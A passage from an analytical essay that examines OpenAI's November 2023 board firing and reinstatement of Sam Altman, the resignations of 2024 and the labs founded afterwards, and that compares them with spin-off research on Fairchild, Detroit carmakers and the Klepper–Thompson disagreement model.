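Sutskever's complaint about Pachocki rested on what Altman had told him directly, but it was also the complaint in which he had the most at stake. He wrote that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him. He may well have been right that he heard two different stories, but he also had a motive to call it lying when Altman might have been indecisive or trying to avoid an argument.

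Murati has since supported one of the most serious claims herself. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. The directors did not rely entirely on Sutskever for her views in 2023 because, according to the digest, she had also told other board members about her doubts.

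The memo also adds to the story of Anthropic's founding. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions, which, according to the memo, were to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. This makes Amodei sound more ambitious than most accounts of his departure do. But Sutskever said at the deposition that he didn't know the conditions precisely, and he was one of the two men Amodei had not wanted in charge. The transcript includes no reply from Amodei.

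### The five days

The directors voted on Thursday, November 16. The next day Altman, who was in a Las Vegas hotel for the Formula One race, joined a video call, where Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement would soon follow. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因"缺乏信任"被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells Hao's account.

OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman. It expected him to stay at the company, but he quit that day. Three senior scientists also resigned, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

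Altman said the directors asked him on Saturday morning to come back. That day, or possibly on Sunday, they were also discussing whether to merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. The Information noted that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, three years after he left it.

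Both Amodeis then joined a call with the board. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe. He said the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors being much more supportive, with Toner the most supportive. This account is one participant's memory two years later, and the transcript includes no response from Toner or the Amodeis.

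OpenAI's lawyer seemed to suggest that Toner favoured Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, and about an article Toner published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered the article praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Replacing her with an ally of Altman would have split the board three to three, so by November the directors were running out of time to remove him. A director who has lost confidence in one lab's leader and thinks well of another lab would naturally be open to a merger, but none of this shows that Toner wanted Altman gone for Anthropic's benefit.

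If the merger had gone through, distrust of Altman would have reduced the number of frontier labs by one. Every other case so far has either added a lab or left the number unchanged.

Murati was trying to bring Altman back. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

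By Monday, Nadella had committed to hiring Altman and said Microsoft would welcome any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. More than 700 of about 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, puts the total staff at about 770. By either count, more than 90% signed. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever also signed. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

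On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, although Sutskever stayed at the company for the time being. D'Angelo remained a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

### Why the legal power failed

Nobody overruled the directors, who still had every power the nonprofit's structure gave them but chose to stop using it. Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, so even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three could have outvoted him and kept Shear in charge.

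The board reinstated Altman because its power covered much less than it seemed to. It could decide who held the title of chief executive and who could sign for the company. But OpenAI depended mostly on people who knew how to train large models and on computers that Microsoft supplied, and the board controlled neither. If the employees had left, the board would still have had its authority under the charter, but almost no staff.

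Mass resignations are usually an empty threat, because most people can't afford to lose their jobs and each person fears being the only one to go. Nadella's offer removed both problems by letting everyone move together to a company that already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. This made the staff's threat believable, whatever Nadella intended. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Nadella's testimony that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI's collapse and protect Microsoft's investment. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a takeover of the board. Nadella disputed this, and the court dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late, without ruling on the allegation. Microsoft could also have pressured the board directly by withholding computing power, though there is no sign that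 it did.

The employees also had a financial stake. Investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion to $90 billion, and many of the staff held a share of that. Aprill and colleagues argue that the letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to profit. They are right that the letter is poor evidence about Altman's honesty, since people could sign it without having a view on it. Some probably signed out of loyalty or because their colleagues had. McCauley testified that others had also told the board that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

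The directors made things harder for themselves by not explaining what Altman had done. They accused him of being "not consistently candid", which left staff to take the word of people they rarely saw over that of a leader who had made many of them rich. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The board had apparently appointed her without making sure that she supported the firing. Toner later said Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

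At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer followed from the way the founders had designed the nonprofit. Its purpose was to make AI benefit humanity, and a lab could conceivably be led so badly that humanity would be better off without it. Sutskever agreed that this was possible in extreme circumstances, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'".

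Toner's argument was sound in principle. A board can fire a chief executive whose staff will follow him out only if it is willing to let the company collapse, because otherwise he can wait for it to give in. But the argument was probably mistaken about the outcome. If the board had held out, the staff and much of the technology would have gone to Microsoft, and the research would have continued there with fewer safeguards, since Microsoft had no nonprofit overseeing it.

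The board gave in within days after hundreds of employees threatened to leave at once. In 2017, Musk had argued with Brockman and Sutskever over whether the ability to leave gives a lab's staff real power. The board's reversal showed that Musk was closer to the truth, at least while the company still needed its researchers.

### Altman's replies

Altman told the jury on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He called the firing "an incredible betrayal". He said that he had put years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it come close to destruction, and that he could have had an easier life and made a lot of money at Microsoft.

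Altman also questioned the board's stated reason for firing him. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), and he pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. This is a fair point, because directors who believed he was too dishonest to run an AGI lab should not have wanted him back within a day. But they might have panicked once they saw the reaction. Altman said he nearly refused to return, then decided to "run back into a burning building to try to save it".

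Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, repeatedly asked Altman whether he told the truth. Altman said he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie, and that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He accepted that people had called him deceptive. William Savitt, Altman's lawyer, called Musk's case "character assassination". A truthful person and a habitual liar would both probably have said they were honest, so these answers are weak evidence of whether Altman is. It would have been more useful to hear him address the memo's claims one by one.

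Altman has been franker about the board's power. In a 2024 podcast that Molo played to the jury, he said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. Molo also pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included the removal of the old board and Nadella's approval of the new one. Altman answered that, technically, the outgoing directors had fired him, rehired him and appointed their successors. This is formally correct, but the directors were not choosing freely, because they faced the loss of nearly all their staff. When asked whether he would ever vote to fire himself, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so".

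### The WilmerHale review

As part of the settlement, the new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, which partly supported each side.

WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, and that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. This counts against Altman's suspicion that the board had another motive. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. But WilmerHale also found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman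 a chance to respond. They had not foreseen that the firing would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second phrase means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him, though people often treat it as an acquittal. A board can dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer believes him, and the firm did not find that the directors had been wrong to stop believing Altman. It also did not find, at least in the published summary, that he had lied.

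According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems hard to reconcile with a memo that discussed the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. The directors probably cared less about whether that model was dangerous than about whether Altman had told the truth about its approval. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept false statements about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had hired him as an expert at $1,500 an hour, and he testified on the assumption that their version of the facts was true.

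If the summary is right, the firing passes the causal test unusually well. The directors kept the products, the Microsoft deal and the rest of the management, and replaced Altman with his own deputy. They presumably would not have fired a chief executive they believed. However, The New York Times reported at the time that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing technology to market too quickly, which is some evidence against this explanation in his case.

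OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check whether the summary represents it fairly. Taylor and Summers also got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed would have reopened the crisis. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

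The new board restored Altman's seat, added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline addressed a weakness in how the old directors got information, since they had learned about Altman's conduct from screenshots sent in a disappearing email.

### Sound charge or second-hand evidence?

Altman's critics think the directors were right about him and merely bungled his removal. Four people who worked with him or supervised him (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) have described much the same behaviour under oath. Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before he or Murati had founded competing labs, so rivalry can't explain it. Sutskever's finances also weigh against rivalry as a motive, since he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion in May 2026 and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

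The four accounts are less independent than they look, because Sutskever relied on Murati for much of what he wrote, and the directors relied on both of them. If Murati misread Altman, some of her mistakes would appear in the others' accounts too. This is the best argument for the opposite view, that a few inexperienced people nearly destroyed a lab based on one executive's screenshots. Sutskever himself said that the process was "rushed" and that the board was inexperienced.

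Murati's position fits neither view neatly. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", created chaos and had sometimes deceived her. But she wanted him to stay, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In June 2026 she said that the company probably would have fallen apart if he had not returned. One can therefore believe most of the charge and still think firing him that week was a mistake.

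The main point of the charge was probably right. Murati and Sutskever had each seen Altman tell colleagues inconsistent things, and the independent directors had caught discrepancies themselves. But the memo justified an investigation, not yet a dismissal. Talking to the half-dozen colleagues it named might have taken a week, and would have given the board either examples it could publish or a reason not to dismiss him.

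But any of those colleagues might have told Altman. Sutskever thought secrecy was essential, and Altman's quick return suggests that Sutskever had reason to worry. With a few weeks' warning, Altman could have rallied the staff and Microsoft before the vote instead of after it. The board might have reduced the risk by suspending him while outside lawyers investigated, though the staff could have revolted over a suspension too. Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but it would not have given them control over the employees or the computers.

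Sutskever has since come to doubt that choosing a better leader would solve the problem. He told Eddy that, with very few exceptions, whoever ends up in charge of AGI will be very good at handling power, and that picking that person will be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for "a saint" to end up in charge, but that it was still worth trying. He was running an AI lab himself by then, so the remark applies to him as well as to Altman, Musk, Amodei and Hassabis.

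Leading a frontier lab means winning over investors, researchers and governments, and people who are bad at that seldom keep the job. The same skill makes a leader hard to remove, so boards will tend to be unable to fire the chief executives they most want to fire. But political skill doesn't make someone a liar, and politicians differ a great deal in honesty. The directors' complaint was that they could not believe what Altman told them, and an equally ambitious successor could have told them the truth.

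## Labs founded since 2023, and what research on spin-off companies shows

Sutskever and Murati supplied most of the case against Altman in 2023. Both left OpenAI within a year of his return and then founded labs, but this does not show that distrust of him led them to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are well known partly because their founders quarrelled, and anyone who studies only famous quarrels will probably conclude that quarrels create labs. A fairer sample includes labs that began without a famous quarrel, and older industries, where employees left to compete with their bosses without the fear that those bosses might control humanity's future.

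### The resignations of 2024

In his farewell post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, Sutskever said he was "confident" that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Six months earlier he had told the board that Altman habitually lied. He had since expressed regret over his "participation in the board's actions", according to Reuters, so he may have changed his mind about Altman. But his 2026 testimony was as harsh as his memo, which makes it more likely that he was being polite in the post.

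He may also have had a financial reason to be polite. At that time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and told a journalist about the terms. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. A public farewell written under such terms is weak evidence of what its writer thought, even though it dates from the departure itself.

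A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a former colleague there, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. Quartz quotes him describing it as a lab with "one goal and one product". The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that protected their work from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) introduced Sutskever as the man who had nearly brought Altman down, and Computing's *Ilya Sutskever forms new AI startup to pursue 'safe superintelligence'* called the remark about commercial pressure "perhaps telling". It was journalists who made the connection to Altman, though. The founders' statement criticised a way of running a lab, and the criticism would have applied to any chief executive who sold products to pay for research.

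Distrust of Altman probably did cause Sutskever's departure. If Altman's firing had held, Sutskever would presumably have stayed on as chief scientist under a leader he had helped to choose. Once Altman was reinstated, Sutskever was working for a man he had tried to remove. But distrust doesn't explain why he started a company when he could have joined Google or a university. Investors gave SSI $1 billion within months of its founding, before it had a product, and few researchers have been able to raise money on those terms.

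Jan Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever. The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over its "core priorities", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power, according to Lawfare. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

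Leike's complaint was about OpenAI as an institution and its priorities. He named no individual and accused nobody of lying. He ended by writing to OpenAI's staff that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed, which suggests he didn't think it was hopeless under Altman. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it, so he may privately have felt deceived, but that is an inference. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards, which strengthened an existing rival but didn't add a new one.

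Kokotajlo had resigned in April. According to Gizmodo, he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he quit after "losing confidence that [OpenAI] would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Lawfare quotes him as having "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". In August 2024, The Decoder reported, he co-signed a letter to California's governor saying that the signers had lost trust that OpenAI would develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". The word "honestly" suggests a worry about character, but all three statements are about the company or its leadership as a group. He was free to name Altman because he had refused the agreement, but he chose not to in any of the three.

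The most direct claim that these people distrusted Altman himself comes from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* summarises a Vox article from May 2024 in which insiders described a loss of trust in him. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures among researchers working on AGI safety, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who also went to Anthropic. Schulman said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and that OpenAI's leaders had supported it, so a departure alone doesn't show that a researcher distrusted them.

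Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI and announced his exit in January 2025, blamed the race between labs, a concern that replacing Altman would not have addressed. According to Fortune (2025), he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and thought the industry was "stuck in a really bad equilibrium" because even a responsible lab has to keep up with rivals that cut corners.

Altman attributes the departures to a poor fit between himself and the safety researchers. In a 2026 New Yorker profile, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. He added that some people want "a leader who is going to be absolutely sure of what they think", but that his field changes very quickly. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he abandoned earlier commitments,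 since a leader can honestly change his mind about how much computing power a team needs, but it doesn't answer the charge that he told two people different things in the same week.

### Murati, and the founders who went back

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She announced Thinking Machines Lab the following February. In 2026, she affirmed under questioning that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Altman said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations witnesses had made.

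Murati distrusted Altman before she founded Thinking Machines, since she had given Sutskever the screenshots in 2023, but it is much less clear whether that distrust led her to found it. She had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and worked under him for ten more months. Thinking Machines also didn't present itself as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Its first product, Tinker, helps researchers adapt open models to particular tasks, which serves a commercial niche more than it addresses concerns about Altman's honesty. She may have left because of Altman, because she wanted to run something herself, or because she could raise a large amount of money. By July 2025 she had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.

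Her co-founders' next moves are better evidence of their own motives. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the founding team, returned to OpenAI, where Altman was still in charge. At least one other researcher followed them. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff, who said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, which the company had apparently since resolved. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs struggle to get enough chips, and that shares in an established lab are a safer investment.

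Zoph and Murati parted on bad terms. Kahn and Goldman cite a Core Memory report that Murati told her staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff that Murati had fired him after he said he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. In public, Murati said only that the company had parted ways with him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, a lab whose founder had complained about Altman's conduct had a bitter dispute of its own within a year.

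Someone who left OpenAI because they thought Altman should not control AGI would be unlikely to return while he still ran it. These three may have distrusted him anyway, since people can work for a leader they distrust if the pay is good enough. But their decision to return shows that any distrust they felt was weaker than the attractions of OpenAI.

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases more than a billion. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta late that year, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of SSI, had already done the same. Both could have joined Meta without thinking badly of the leaders they left, Murati and Sutskever. Meta hired co-founders of two rival labs within a few months, so money has to be a large part of any explanation of why people move between AI labs.

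### Labs that began for other reasons

Three researchers in their early thirties founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on the open model Llama. They said they wanted to build open models and a strong European competitor to the American labs, and they raised €105 million within weeks. They complained that the leading labs were becoming closed, but they didn't attribute this to the character of Hassabis or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

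Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in China the same year. He ran a hedge fund that used AI to trade and already owned thousands of graphics chips. He told Chinese interviewers that he was curious about general intelligence and that China should contribute original research instead of always following others. He had never worked at a frontier lab, so he did not start DeepSeek out of distrust of a former boss at one.

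AMI Labs is a mixed case. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded Meta's AI research group in 2013, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start the company. He had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Meta was spending heavily on language models. In the summer of 2025, it had also hired Alexandr Wang, the young founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead its AI work, which put LeCun under him.

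LeCun later told the Financial Times that Wang lacked research experience, although he also called him a fast learner. He doubted Wang's ability in one domain but didn't suggest that Wang was dangerous. When he left, he thanked Zuckerberg and said Meta would be a partner of the new company. He also let someone else be chief executive of AMI Labs, which counts against the idea that he mainly wanted to be in charge. The technical disagreement was old and public, and it was enough reason to leave on its own, so the change of management probably affected when he left more than whether he did.

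The table separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a founder distrusted a particular person before starting the lab, and whether that distrust led the founder to start it.

| Lab | Distrust of a person before the founding | Link to the founding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Disputed: Musk feared Page, but Altman's proposal named only Google | Contributed to Musk's funding |
| Anthropic (2021) | Documented, mostly in later accounts | Probably decided the timing |
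| xAI (2023) | Disputed: Musk accused OpenAI of a "bait and switch" in 2022 | Probably minor |
| Mistral (2023) | Absent | None |
| DeepSeek (2023) | Absent | None |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Documented in Sutskever's 2023 memo | Inferred, and likely for his departure |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | Documented in Murati's sworn testimony | Inferred, and weak |
| AMI Labs (2025) | Disputed: LeCun doubted a manager's experience | Secondary to a technical dispute |

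"Absent" means that the founders have not publicly expressed such distrust. They may have had private reasons, but labs whose founders gave other reasons appeared in the same years as SSI and Thinking Machines and raised money just as easily.

### Eight engineers leave William Shockley

Economists call a company a spin-off when its founders left an existing company in the same industry. The best-known example in technology came out of a laboratory that William Shockley set up in California to make silicon transistors, around the time he shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on the transistor. Shockley recruited some of the best young engineers in the country but managed them terribly. After a secretary cut her hand on a pin, he suspected sabotage and wanted his staff to take lie-detector tests. He also moved the lab's effort from silicon transistors to a more complicated device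 of his own.

In 1957, several of Shockley's engineers asked Arnold Beckman, whose company paid for the laboratory, to put somebody else in charge. Beckman considered it but kept Shockley. Eight of the engineers then looked for a company that would hire them as a group. Arthur Rock, a young banker, told them to start their own, and found a defence contractor on Long Island, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, to pay for it. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which later co-invented the integrated circuit.

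Fairchild Semiconductor is a clearer case of distrust in a leader causing a spin-off than any AI lab is. The engineers asked for a substitute leader before they left, so it is hard to argue that they simply wanted to run a company. But a bad boss explains only why they quit, not why they started a competitor. Fairchild exists because a banker knew where to find the money, much as Anthropic exists partly because Kaplan suggested a company when Amodei was considering DeepMind.

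Fairchild then lost its own people in the same way. It produced 24 spin-offs, according to *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009). Charles Sporck, the head of production, left in 1967 because the parent company gave him little recognition and few stock options. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the original eight, founded Intel in 1968 after tensions with the parent company and failures to turn research into products. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, founded AMD the next year after clashing with a chief executive hired from Motorola.

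### A theory of spin-offs without liars

Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson studied 30 spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers, using historical accounts and the founders' own testimony. In these histories, senior people more often left after losing an argument over a technical idea or how to run the company than for the reasons earlier theories gave. Those theories assumed that employees left to keep the profits from a discovery, or because their employer had little use for it.

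They then built a model of how this happens. A company has to choose a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ. Its value is

A − (x − θ)²

so it loses more the further it strays from the best strategy. In each period, every manager receives some imperfect evidence about θ, updates their opinion and tells the others honestly what they now think. The company then follows a weighted average of all the opinions, in which influential managers count for more.

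Suppose that a manager thinks the best strategy is m. By her reckoning, the company is losing (m − x)² by following x instead. If starting a new company costs k, she leaves as soon as

(m − x)² ≥ k

For example, if she thinks the right answer is 10 and the company has settled on 7, she sees a loss of 9. She will leave if starting a new company costs 9 or less.

It is hard to explain why a manager and her colleagues still disagree after talking. An earlier paper, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), notes that rational people who talk to each other cannot keep disagreeing, because each treats the others' opinions as evidence until everyone agrees. The paper therefore assumes that one manager is better informed than her colleagues realise. She rightly gives her own evidence extra weight, while they give it no more weight than anyone else's.

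Several results follow:

- A spin-off is unlikely at first, because nobody has enough evidence to disagree strongly. The risk rises as opinions drift apart and falls again once everyone has learned roughly what works.
- Anything that reduces the better-informed manager's influence, such as a takeover or a new chief executive, makes her more likely to leave. If she has full control, she never leaves.
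- A lower cost of starting a company means that a smaller disagreement is enough.
- Companies with an unusually well-informed manager perform better and also produce more spin-offs, so the best companies lose the most people to new rivals.

Klepper and Thompson assume that nobody in the model lies, which they say keeps the mathematics manageable. The model therefore shows that honest disagreement is enough to produce a spin-off, but it can't show that distrust is unimportant. Distrust would probably make splits more common. A manager who thinks her boss is lying has no reason to treat his opinion as evidence, so talking no longer brings them closer to agreement. Amodei seems to have reached this point with Altman over the Microsoft contract.

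The main predictions match what researchers have found across industries as different as disk drives and law firms, and OpenAI fits most of them.

| Pattern in other industries | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Spin-offs become more common until a company is about 14, then rarer | It was five, eight and nine years old when the founders of Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines started their labs or left to do so |
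| They cluster around takeovers and changes of chief executive | Altman took over in 2019, and the board fired and rehired him in 2023 |
| Better companies produce more of them | It was the leading lab for much of this period |
| Better companies produce better ones | Anthropic became its closest rival, though SSI had released no model by January 2026 |

Three spin-offs are far too few to confirm a statistical pattern, and these were known before anyone made the comparison. The table shows only that departures from OpenAI are about what one would expect at a successful company of its age that had been through a leadership fight. AMI Labs also fits the pattern, since LeCun left Meta within months after it brought in an outsider to run its AI work.

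### Detroit

In *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009), Klepper tested these ideas on a much larger scale. He traced the origins of all 725 firms that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966, and recorded whether their founders had worked for another car maker. Michigan had 59 spin-offs, or 44% of its entrants. Ohio and Indiana came next with 16 each, or 18% and 23% of their entrants respectively. By 1910, seven of the ten largest producers were in the Detroit area.

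The first major Detroit firm was Olds Motor Works. To raise money, its founder, Ransom Olds, had given control to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little manufacturing experience. They fought over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and in 1904 Smith's side forced Olds out. He promptly founded a rival, Reo. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer also left, after the Smith family withdrew support for their new car at the last minute. Their grievance may have resembled that of researchers at OpenAI who felt that the company had promised them computing power and not delivered it.

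Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, attributes the city's dominance to four successful early firms and the many strong spin-offs they produced, rather than to the usual advantages of being near competitors. Pillai, in *Scaling Production*, argues instead that Detroit already led the industry by 1903, that its firms won by working out how to manufacture cars in quantity, and that some of the key companies Klepper counted may not have been spin-offs at all. The dispute is mostly about why the industry settled in Detroit, so it does not affect the stories of Olds and his engineers. But the number of AI spin-offs also depends on the definition, since OpenAI's staff came partly from Google while its two chairmen did not, and Musk had helped to run OpenAI before founding xAI but never worked there as a researcher.

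A more serious limitation is that Klepper's own 2009 model, which contains no disagreement, also predicts that the best firms produce the most and strongest spin-offs. In the model, every senior employee is equally likely to consider leaving, but those at good companies have more to gain by doing so because they have learned more there. Statistics on which firms produce spin-offs therefore can't show whether the founders were angry, ambitious or simply well trained. That requires individual histories, which have the same weaknesses for the car industry as for AI.

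### How much of the AI pattern is ordinary?

Klepper and Thompson list 13 leading semiconductor spin-offs in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986. They attribute nine of them at least partly to management conflict or personal tensions, and the other four only to disagreements over technology. These splits happened even though nobody thought the companies' managers might become dictators of the world. It is therefore quite normal in a fast-growing technology industry for a senior person to fall out with the boss, leave with some colleagues and start a competitor. When this happens at OpenAI, the quarrel alone is poor evidence that fear about AGI caused the split.

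Klepper and Thompson chose the most successful companies, whose founders had the usual reasons to tell a good story, so that figure shouldn't be read as the share of all spin-offs that come from quarrels. The research also leaves out everyone who distrusted a boss and stayed, because it starts from people who founded companies. It therefore can't show how likely distrust is to produce a new firm.

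Some of those ordinary management conflicts were surely personal too, about whether a particular boss was competent or honest, as the one at Shockley's company was. The base rate is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that AI is special than against the idea that leaders matter.

OpenAI would probably have produced at least one or two rival labs by 2025 even under a chief executive everybody trusted. It led its field, few people knew how to do what it did, and investors would pay a billion dollars for a company without a product. In the model's terms, k had become very small compared with what the founders thought they could achieve. Distrust of Altman more likely determined who left, when, and which colleagues went with them.

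Even the moral tone of some AI labs has precedents. Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spin-offs were founded to continue with ideas the parent company was abandoning. SSI, a research lab with no products and a single ambitious aim, looks much like OpenAI did in 2015.

Belief in existential stakes does change two things. The first is how much disagreement people will tolerate. Klepper and Thompson's model has no term for this, but one can multiply the perceived loss by a number s for how much is at stake, so that the manager leaves when

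s(m − x)² ≥ k

If s is 100 times larger, she will leave over a disagreement one-tenth as large. A researcher who thinks mistakes could kill everyone may therefore quit over an evasive answer that a car engineer would have complained about and then forgotten.

The second is what leaving can achieve. After Ransom Olds walked out, the Smiths' bad decisions could no longer hurt him. A researcher who fears that OpenAI will build something catastrophic is in just as much danger after resigning. Starting a rival makes sense for this person only if the new lab would reduce the danger more than the added competition would increase it. Sutskever's announcement tried to reconcile competition with safety, promising to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

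This may be why people with the strongest fears have responded so differently. Sutskever founded a lab, Leike joined one, and Kokotajlo put his shares at risk so that he could criticise OpenAI freely, then started a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI. Ordinary ambition doesn't explain Kokotajlo's choice well, and his departure would not appear in research on spin-offs because it produced no new AI company.

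## How OpenAI and Anthropic have competed and cooperated, 2022–2026

Anthropic's founders accepted more competition in 2021 in the hope of making AI safer overall. Dario Amodei still thinks they were right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that other companies copy a careful company's practices, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Journalists often blame his feud with Altman for some of that acceleration. To check this, we need to find decisions the two labs would have made later or differently if their leaders had trusted each other.

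### The launch of ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 may be the best example of competition between OpenAI and Anthropic speeding up a product launch. According to Reuters, OpenAI learned that autumn that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing one. They released it two weeks later.

Both labs were already well advanced in building chatbots, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, early in 2022 but, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant" while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. After the rumours about Anthropic arrived in mid-November 2022, one person recalled, the staff suddenly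 had to ship it within two weeks.
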